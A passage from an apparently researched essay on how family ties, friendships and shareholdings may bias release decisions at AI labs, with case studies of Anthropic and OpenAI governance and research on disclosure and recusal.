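Making a board more independent can also strengthen the chief executive's ties to other executives. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, studied companies that new regulations forced to make their boards more independent. Their chief executives ended up more closely connected to their top executives, partly because they appointed people they already knew. This did not happen at companies where the chief executive gained social ties to the independent directors instead. At an AI lab, executives usually approve releases, so a more independent board would do little good if the chief executive responded by appointing executives she already knew well.

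### Keeping quiet

Sometimes a person who knows about a problem says nothing. Suppose an evaluator thinks a safeguard is too weak, but her manager has already told the chief executive that it works. The manager is a close friend who recruited her, and she will receive a large block of shares only if she stays another year. She could lose the friendship, the job or the shares by objecting, while nobody will ask what she thought if she keeps quiet and nothing goes wrong.

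Financial and personal pressures can easily combine. The director in the Sanchez case was an old friend of the chairman and, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, earned more than 30% of his income from directors' fees.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an ordinary request could put pressure on employees without anyone making a threat. The company had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic (2026) explained in the model's system card that the model did too well on the benchmark tasks for them to rule this out any longer. The company therefore relied mainly on staff members' impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

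METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recounts that five of the 16 employees surveyed did not initially choose the answer that implied the least risk. Anthropic sent them direct messages to ask what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or on reflection had become more doubtful about the model's abilities, although one never directly answered the question. METR objected that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

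METR had no reason to think that the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, since it found the survey too weak to support that conclusion. One problem was that the survey's most reassuring option was a less than 50% chance that the model could soon replace such a researcher, which still allows for a great deal of risk.

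The review contains no evidence that friendships influenced the answers, but they could do so through follow-up messages. An employee who has given an unwelcome answer may find it harder to stick to it when a friend writes to ask whether she meant it.

### Ties that favour delay, and ties that help

A personal tie can also weigh against release. A reviewer might side with a friend who has warned against a launch, because approving it would be a public rejection of the friend's work. Another might overcorrect, as Davis's engineer could, and be too hard on a friend's product. Similar overcorrection may explain why the non-profit directors in Norman and Rose's experiment were stricter with their friends, although the result could also reflect a wish to protect a friend from doing something wrong.

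Close relationships can also make a lab safer by making people more willing to report problems. An engineer who discovers a flaw the night before a launch is more likely to phone an executive she knows well than one she has never spoken to. Similarly, Fracassi and Tate discuss the possibility that a company's chief executive will share private information more readily with friendly directors and get better advice in return.

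Kim and Lu found that closer ties between the chief executive and other executives went with better operating performance, but only in companies that outsiders find hard to learn about. This gives some support to the idea that closeness is useful when information is hard to get. AI labs are probably such companies, since outsiders can rarely inspect an unreleased model. But operating performance measures business success, which might be higher simply because executives who get on well are quicker to launch.

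A personal relationship can help and harm at the same time. IEDP's *Corporate Governance and the Old Boys' Network* reports on a study of the largest French companies from 1994 to 2001, which found that close ties within a board can hurt performance. The researcher, Dr Nguyen, thinks such ties improve the flow of information but make directors less willing to be tough on the chief executive. If he is right, a lab has good reason to encourage friendships between the people who find problems and the people who fix them, but to have someone less close to them give the final approval.

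### When a tie changes the answer

A simple calculation shows how strong these influences must be to alter a decision. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model now will cause a serious harm that a delay would prevent. Let *L* be the size of that loss and *B* the benefit to society of releasing the model now instead of later. Delay is the right choice if the expected harm is greater than the benefit:

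*p* × *L* > *B*

If the loss is 1,000 and the benefit is 20, the threshold is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. The lab should wait if the chance of serious harm is higher than that.

Now suppose that a delay would also upset the decider's friend, and that the decider minds this as much as a public loss of 10. She will release the model unless the expected harm exceeds 30, which raises her threshold to 3%. If the true chance of harm is 2.5%, the expected harm is 25. An impartial decider would wait, because 25 is more than the public loss of 20 from a delay. The conflicted decider releases the model because 25 is less than 30, and this leaves the public worse off by 5 on average.

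The friendship makes no difference if the chance of harm is 1% or 5%, because both deciders would make the same choice. A friendship can also make the decider more cautious. If the friend is on the safety team and a release would upset them, the decider's threshold falls to 1%. She would then hold back a model with a 1.5% chance of causing serious harm, even though the benefit of releasing it is 20 and the expected harm is 15.

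A personal tie can also lead someone to misread the evidence. Suppose a decider has nothing personal to lose from either choice, but trusts a friend's optimistic account of the safeguards and so takes a 2.5% risk to be 1.8%. She estimates the expected harm at 18, which is less than 20, so she releases the model. Changing her motives alone would not correct this mistake, because she is already trying to do what is best for the public. She needs a better estimate, perhaps from someone who has no connection with her friend.

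The two effects compound. A decider who underestimates risks in that proportion and also feels the private cost of 10 will release models with a true risk of up to about 4.2%, more than twice the correct threshold. Making her sell her shares or step back from a friendship might reduce the private cost, but it would not undo a belief she has already formed. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, the agents kept their biased valuations even when they could earn money by being accurate.

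### Do organisational incentives matter more?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that the main problem is the organisational incentives that affect everyone at a lab. If those incentives make any executive there feel a private loss of 30 from delay, they alone raise the threshold in the example above from 2% to 5%, and a friendship worth another 10 raises it only to 6%. Replacing a reviewer who is married to the head of product with a stranger who owns just as many shares would then achieve fairly little.

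Some evidence supports this view. The agents in the mock company sale leaned towards their own side whether or not they had got to know the person they were advising. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, tested the question more directly in a field experiment at a company. When managers earned a fixed wage, they favoured workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability. Once managers could earn performance bonuses, they favoured the most able workers, regardless of social ties. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial, more social ties lowered the company's average productivity under fixed wages but had no effect under bonuses.

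A strong incentive can therefore override a friendship. But those bonuses rewarded managers for getting more work done, which was what the company wanted. An AI executive's shares reward her when the lab becomes more valuable, and she earns nothing extra for being right about a risk. If her friends also want the launch, her shares and her friendships both give her a reason to approve it.

Ties also seem to matter among people who face similar incentives. The directors in the biotech experiment were all responsible for the same company and had no bonus of their own at stake, yet the imagined friendship changed what many of them did. Fracassi and Tate found differences between connected and unconnected directors, all of whom sat on the boards of large listed companies. A lab can assign a different reviewer far more easily than it can free itself from competition. The sceptic's best point may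 be that removing the obvious friendships could make a lab complacent, because its process would look impartial while everyone involved still gained from approving the release.

To help distinguish the effects of personal ties from those of organisational incentives, labs could ask every reviewer to write down an estimate of the risk before any discussion, and keep a confidential record of the reviewers' ties and shareholdings. If reviewers close to the product team gave lower estimates than colleagues with similar stakes in the lab, that would suggest personal ties had an effect, particularly if the lab had assigned the reviewers at random. If all the reviewers gave similar estimates, but outsiders with the same evidence gave much higher ones, organisational incentives would be a more likely cause. The difference could also arise because people who think AI is fairly safe may be more willing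 to work at a lab.

Each lab releases only a few major models a year, so gathering enough cases could take a long time. An experiment would be faster. Researchers could give safety staff at several labs the same fictional risk report and randomly vary whether its author is a friend and whether the reader stands to gain from the launch. The friendships would be imaginary, as in the biotech study, but researchers could measure the two influences separately and see whether each strengthens the other.

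## Personal ties on record at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chair of its board, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. He shares the final decision on releases with the Responsible Scaling Officer. She is both chair and president, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public.

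She is also involved in launches as an executive. In late 2025 the chief technology officer, who oversees all of Anthropic's engineering, reported to her, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). When a decision relies so heavily on marginal risk analysis that the board must approve it, she would, as chair, be ruling on her brother's decision and on work by people she manages. This conflict follows from the posts she and her brother hold and does not show how she has voted.

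The other five co-founders are not related to the Amodeis but have worked with them for a long time. All seven left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls them "close-knit" and says some of them met more than a decade ago. Anthropic treats this closeness as a strength. Its prospectus describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gives them joint control of just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters. A Delaware judge would probably want to know more about such long friendships before accepting that one co-founder could rule impartially on another's work.

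### Holden Karnofsky and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president and co-founder Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic did not announce his appointment. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in February in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile. Two people with direct knowledge described his work to them, and Anthropic confirmed it. A spokesperson said he was a "member of the technical staff" and reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and another co-founder.

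Anthropic had made Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer three months earlier, so Karnofsky was helping to write rules that his manager, Kaplan, and his brother-in-law, Dario Amodei, would apply. The three had known one another for years. Karnofsky and Dario used to be roommates, and Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while they were engaged.

Karnofsky had strong qualifications for the job, and Anthropic might well have wanted him regardless of his marriage. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says he had also studied the principles behind voluntary commitments such as the Responsible Scaling Policy while at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

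Karnofsky's marriage also gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, which introduces an interview recorded in July 2025, acknowledges the stake and says it made it impossible for him to be seen as independent wherever he worked. That is a fair point about his credibility, because readers would have discounted his praise for Anthropic even if he had stayed at a think tank. But he has more power inside the company, where he can draft rules that he could only comment on as an outsider.

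*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits Karnofsky with leading the development of the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. That version dropped several earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether people can trust the company's promises after the change. He also notes that Karnofsky advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

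Karnofsky defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that he said gave his own views, not Anthropic's. He expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

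GovAI sets out another argument for the change, besides Anthropic's worry about falling behind less careful developers. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company with this conflict of interest may report such findings less often, so a gentler rule could produce more honest reports.

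A critic could reply that Anthropic might have addressed this problem by having someone with no financial stake make the finding. Relaxing the commitment made the policy less likely to force an expensive delay, which a household with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares would also want.

Karnofsky's reasons may be sincere. Months before the new version appeared, he told 80,000 Hours that many AI developers do not want to slow down and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal from the race. He also said that the world was handling AI about as badly as possible, and that only government rules binding every company could make the risk low. Such rules would restrict his wife's company too. But he already had his stake in Anthropic when he said this, so his consistency is not evidence of what he would have thought without it.

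Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). If Anthropic followed that procedure for the new version, whose drafting Karnofsky had led, his brother-in-law and his manager proposed it, and a board that included his wife approved it. The trustees had no financial stake in the company, but their role was only advisory.

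### What the co-founders own

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offer price was $83 a share, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Each co-founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. The table shows the value of their remaining shares at the offer price, based on share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

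| Co-founder | Role | Shares after the offering | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 237,259,602 | $19.7 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 238,030,562 | $19.8 billion |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 240,794,662 | $20.0 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 238,893,462 | $19.8 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 238,972,792 | $19.8 billion |
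| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 240,005,472 | $19.9 billion |
| Christopher Olah | Head of interpretability research | 239,504,042 | $19.9 billion |

These values are slightly too high because each total includes about 2.2 million options, which the holder must pay to convert into shares. Each total also includes about 640,000 restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. Daniela Amodei's total includes her husband's options and units as well as her own.

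The seven stakes add up to about $139 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives a figure of $150 billion, or about 10% of the company.

The co-founders' ranking by shareholding depends on the version of the prospectus and on which shares one counts. When Anthropic first filed it on October 26, Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO Dario Amodei* named five who held more than the chief executive. In the later figures, all six of the other co-founders do. But Dario Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds (accounts for charitable giving), and including these puts him first. The differences hardly matter for a release decision, since the largest of the seven stakes is less than 2% bigger than the smallest.

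A 1% fall in the share price would cost each co-founder about $200 million on paper, and the Amodei siblings nearly $400 million together. On the first day of trading, the price rose by $14.17, which added about $3.4 billion to each co-founder's stake. A launch or delay that moves the share price could therefore change the decision-makers' wealth by hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The siblings' stakes are also so similar that their family tie adds little to the financial pressure on either of them. Dario Amodei would have almost $20 billion at risk even if the president were not his sister. The tie matters more for the board's ability to check him, because its chair is loyal to him as a sister and her fortune depends on the same share price.

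The terms of the listing may make the co-founders a little more careful. They have agreed not to sell their remaining shares for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a model released in that period soon caused a disaster that people traced to Anthropic, they would still hold nearly all the shares they had at the start. The restriction gives them much less reason to prevent harm that takes years to appear. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

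Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. An AI-generated summary above the Reuters report in The Straits Times describes the pledge as 80% of their equity, which would exclude their other assets. Under either version, a co-founder who now holds $19.8 billion in shares would keep about $4 billion.

A pledge like this makes greed less likely to drive a decision, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. The co-founders will presumably choose the causes, and a donor who believes that each billion dollars will save many lives has a strong reason to want the shares to rise. Thompson's definition covers this motive, because a secondary interest can be admirable. Release decisions would be more independent if the co-founders had already handed over the shares and could neither vote them nor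 choose where the money went.

Anthropic's outside directors own far less. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, and Christopher Liddell each hold 9,410 stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. Vas Narasimhan holds about 176,000 shares, worth $14.6 million. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million. Yasmin Razavi owns no shares in her own name but is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds have invested in Anthropic.

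Dario Amodei answers people who doubt Anthropic's motives by saying that the company has repeatedly made choices that cost it money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin had listed decisions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's stated aims, including the weakening of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei responded with his own list, including very strict filtering of biology questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a delay to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

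Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. The delay to Mythos is evidence that equity does not always determine release decisions, but it does not show that the company delayed long enough or would delay again in a closer case.

### Ties on OpenAI's board

Karnofsky had been in a similar position before. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave the lab a large grant, until 2021. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research for part of that time, and Daniela Amodei became its vice-president of safety and policy. As a director, Karnofsky was therefore supposed to oversee the work of his brother-in-law and his wife. Open Philanthropy disclosed his ties to the Amodeis when it announced the grant. He left the board the year they founded Anthropic, when staying would have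 meant overseeing a competitor of his wife's company.

Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, joined OpenAI's board in 2020. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Zilis had twins with Musk in November 2021, which the public learned from an *Insider* report in July 2022. She left the board in 2023, the year Musk founded the rival lab xAI, and joined his lawsuit against OpenAI as a plaintiff in 2024.

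It is harder to say which way this tie would have pushed her. A director close to a future competitor might want to slow OpenAI's launches, might share Musk's stated worries about safety, or might pass on information. She had no obvious opportunity to influence the release of ChatGPT, the most important launch of her time there. Helen Toner, another director, said in 2024 that the board had not known about it in advance and had learned of it from Twitter in November 2022.

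Other directors have had business interests in the field. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe sells access to models from several labs. Bret Taylor, who became chair in November 2023, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents partly on OpenAI's models. Both men could gain or lose from an OpenAI release. For example, a better model might help Sierra, while a new ChatGPT feature might take customers from Poe.

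Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. But he has invested in many other businesses, some of which deal with OpenAI or could benefit from its growth. They include Reddit, which licensed its content to OpenAI in 2024, and Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. When OpenAI and Reddit announced their deal, they disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder. They also said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that OpenAI's independent directors had approved the deal.

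Altman's legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, was more contentious. Toner said that he had not told the board about it. OpenAI replied that the arrangement had always been temporary and that he had no personal financial interest in the fund. He gave up control of it in 2024. Choosing which start-ups get early access to a new model is a release decision, so it matters who controls a fund that invests in such companies, even if that person takes none of the profits.

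### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were D'Angelo, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Ilya Sutskever, the lab's chief scientist. Their public explanation was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Five days later the company announced his return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

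Part of the dispute was about how OpenAI approved releases. Toner told *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gives an example in her book *The Optimist* (2025). In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

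Hagey also writes that Altman later told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the panel. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not confirm this.

Murati has since described such an incident under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, in a video deposition shown at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

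Her testimony carries more weight than an anonymous briefing, because she faced a penalty for lying and had direct knowledge of the conversation. But she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a secondary interest. Even if Altman's statement was false, he may have misunderstood the lawyers rather than lied, although Murati evidently did not think so.

When Musk's lawyer asked Altman at the trial whether he was an honest person, Altman said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to "yes", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The lawyer also asked him about former colleagues' statements, including Murati's description of him as telling different people opposite things. Altman repeatedly replied that he had not seen their testimony.

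In his lawsuit, Elon Musk accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit project into a business that would make them rich. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. On May 18, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

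The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled anyone about safety. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and that the jury deliberated for less than two hours. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk's ownership of xAI is a good reason to be cautious about his version of events. It matters less for Murati's testimony, which should be judged on her own knowledge and motives.

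After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine why the board had removed him. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted because their relationship with Altman had broken down and they no longer trusted him, not because they were concerned about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that they had the power to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

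OpenAI cites this review in its defence. When Toner repeated her criticisms in May 2024, Taylor said he was disappointed and pointed to WilmerHale's conclusion about safety. He and Larry Summers, who had joined the board with him, also wrote in *The Economist* that they rejected Toner and McCauley's claims and had found Altman highly forthcoming.

The review and Toner's account may conflict less than they seem. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he misinforms them about safety approvals, without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale dealt with the approvals, because OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. They had not taken part in the original dispute and may have been fair. Still, a judge applying the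 reasoning in the Oracle case would have expected them to prove their independence.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Many of them admired him, and many also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His removal put that sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

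Both motives gave employees a reason to sign, so the number of signatures cannot show how much each mattered. Some employees may have signed for neither reason. Toner said that staff believed they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company, and that some were afraid to oppose him. An employee who feared losing her job, her colleagues and a large payment could have signed without feeling any loyalty to Altman.

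Closer friendships may have affected Sutskever. He had officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019, and Brockman resigned in protest on the day of Altman's removal. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Brockman's wife, Anna, wept and pleaded with Sutskever to change his mind. On November 20, Sutskever publicly said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the staff letter. He may have given way to his friends or concluded that the company was about to collapse, which would have been a good reason to reverse course regardless of his friendships.

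Personal trust also influenced the decision to remove Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a long memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and he acknowledged that he had relied on her account of some events without checking with the other people involved. Her information may have been accurate, but the board needed better evidence than Sutskever's trust in her to dismiss a chief executive for being unreliable.

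The directors who opposed Altman had ties to a competitor, too. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, which was led by Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, and Altman objected to it. After removing him, the board asked Dario Amodei about merging the two labs, and he refused. Altman's supporters could see a conflict of interest in this. However, Toner had no shares in Anthropic, and her former job is a much weaker tie than a marriage or a $20 billion stake.

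### Whether a tie has changed a release

None of the filings, testimony and reporting described here shows that a family relationship or friendship changed the decision to release a particular model. The closest evidence is Toner's and Murati's complaint that Altman had misinformed colleagues about approvals. Neither claimed that he did so to help a friend or relative, and Hagey's account does not show that a different answer from the panel would have stopped a launch.

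Personal ties probably had more influence on who would make later decisions. Loyalty to Altman was very likely one of the reasons he got his job back, and he has had the final say on OpenAI's releases ever since. At Anthropic, Karnofsky led the rewrite of a policy that applies to every later model. In both cases the effect on any single release is an inference, because nobody outside the labs knows what another chief executive or policy author would have done.

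The lack of a proven case in which a personal tie affected a release is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the most revealing material about OpenAI became public only through a billionaire's lawsuit against the company. To identify such a case, an outsider would need to know at least who took part in the release decision and whether anyone with a personal tie stepped aside.

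## Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure and recusal are probably the oldest remedies for a conflict of interest. Disclosure tells the people who rely on a decision-maker's judgement what else that person has at stake, so that they can trust the judgement less, ask for a second opinion or object. Recusal takes the decision away from the person with the conflict and gives it to someone else.

Disclosure leaves the conflict in place, so its value depends on what the audience can do with the information. A patient who learns that her surgeon owns shares in the company that makes the implants he uses can see another surgeon. A lab's directors who learn that a reviewer is married to the head of product can ask for a different reviewer. The public can complain if it learns the same thing, but it can't opt out of the risk if the lab releases the model. Recusal doesn't depend on an audience acting,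 but it requires a replacement who knows enough to decide and doesn't have the same conflict.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended the three-year, $30 million grant that brought Karnofsky, then its executive director, onto OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons along with a statement of the relationships involved. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

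The statement disclosed more than most organisations would have. It named the people concerned and included an engagement and a shared home, which most conflict-of-interest rules would not have covered. But OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before it was published, so the recipient could comment on the public account of its own grant. The page also did not indicate that Karnofsky or the two advisers had kept out of the decision. Readers could not tell whether anyone without such ties had independently concluded that the grant was a good idea.

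In the same year, Open Philanthropy decided to stop publishing most statements of this kind, which it had published voluntarily.

### Karnofsky's statements about his wife's shares

In 2023, as Karnofsky was starting to work on safety standards for AI companies, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how he would handle his conflict of interest. He replied that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding. She had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings. He wrote that he might limit himself to giving advice without formal powers, or might even decide that he couldn't work in the area at all.

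One critic worried more about self-deception than dishonesty. AI companies could adopt voluntary standards that mostly just looked helpful to avoid regulation, and a person with money in those companies might sincerely come to believe the standards were good enough. Disclosure can't fully answer this objection. It gives readers a reason to check Karnofsky's arguments carefully, but neither he nor they can tell which conclusions he would have reached without the shares.

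Karnofsky's conflict of interest came up again when he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he no longer did much work on grants and wanted to end any confusion about his role in them, especially because of his marriage. A reader replied that the conflict was more alarming if he was going to influence national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was trying to reduce the conflict, for example by selling the equity.

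Karnofsky gave three reasons why his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all her Anthropic shares. It was her decision. The shares had important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how Anthropic was governed. And he couldn't claim to be impartial even without the shares, because he would still be married to the president of an AI company. He added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he supported were more likely to lower the shares' value than raise it.

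His third reason is only partly convincing. Selling the shares would not have made him independent, but a marriage to an AI executive creates a bigger conflict when the couple also stand to gain billions of dollars.

The point about voting rights has weakened since Anthropic listed its shares. The co-founders' joint control now comes from a single special share, which Anthropic describes in its prospectus as having no economic rights. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express. A founder could therefore probably sell a great many ordinary shares and keep most of her influence.

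Karnofsky's candour allowed critics to ask him the right questions, but his statements only described his situation at the time and did not restrict what he did next. In 2024 he told readers that his new job gave him no authority over grants or any significant resources except his own time. By January 2025 he was working on Anthropic's safety framework, and the public learned this from Mathews and Goldman. A new disclosure would have been most useful then, because his greater power had made the conflict much more important.

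### What American securities law requires

Anthropic had to make certain disclosures when it decided to sell shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K lists what companies must include in a prospectus and in many later reports. Item 401 requires companies to disclose any family relationship among their directors and executive officers, whether by blood, marriage or adoption, up to first cousins.

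Item 404 requires a company to describe any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which it takes part and a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, large shareholders, their immediate families, and anyone who shares their home other than tenants and employees. The company must also explain how it reviews and approves such transactions.

Item 401 applies to the Amodei siblings because both are directors and executives. It would not normally apply to Karnofsky's marriage, since he joined as a member of the technical staff, not as an executive officer. Item 404 applies to his job if he earns more than $120,000, because he is one director's husband and another's brother-in-law.

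These rules have made a lot of information public. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, explains that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Most listed companies must leave nominations to independent directors, but a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect the board, is exempt. Disclosures under related rules on executive pay are even more detailed. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 included $97,055 for private flights and $625 for a valuation report, and that he and his sister each received $1.15 million from a share buyback.

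An investor can therefore find out what Anthropic spent on a valuation report for its chief executive. But neither item requires the company to disclose who reviewed a model, whether any reviewers were related, or whether anyone recused themselves. Item 404 covers transactions with related persons, and releasing a model to customers usually isn't one, even if it makes those people billions of dollars richer.

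The rules also don't cover some ties at all. Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* reports that Dario Amodei's wife, Cami Clark, informally advises Anthropic. If Anthropic doesn't pay her and she has no executive post, neither item requires it to explain what she advises on. Friends who live apart are not related persons, however close they are. Karnofsky's engagement in 2017 would not have counted as a family relationship under Item 401 either, so Open Philanthropy's voluntary statement in some ways revealed more than the law would have required.

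The main advantage of the securities rules is that a listed company can't choose to stop following them and can be liable for false statements. But they are designed to protect investors, who mainly need to know whether insiders are using the company's money to benefit themselves or their relatives, while people who might be harmed by an unsafe model need different information.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

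Disclosing a conflict can also change how the conflicted person behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received written advice from another volunteer who had seen the jars for longer and from closer up.

The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's answer was. They paid the others more if the estimator's answer was high, and told only some of the estimators about this arrangement.

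| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

The estimators trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict. They went about $6 below it on average, compared with about $3 when they didn't know. But the advisers had raised their figures by about $4, which more than offset the larger discount. As a result, the advisers earned more with disclosure than without it, and the estimators earned less.

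The researchers suggested that an adviser who expects people to discount her advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They also suggested that she may feel free to exaggerate because she has given fair warning. Rose and colleagues later proposed this second explanation, called moral licence, for company directors who disclosed a friendship.

Later experiments suggest how to make disclosure work better. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that after an adviser disclosed a conflict, people could trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it might look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or people could decide in private. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they knew they would have to disclose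 it.

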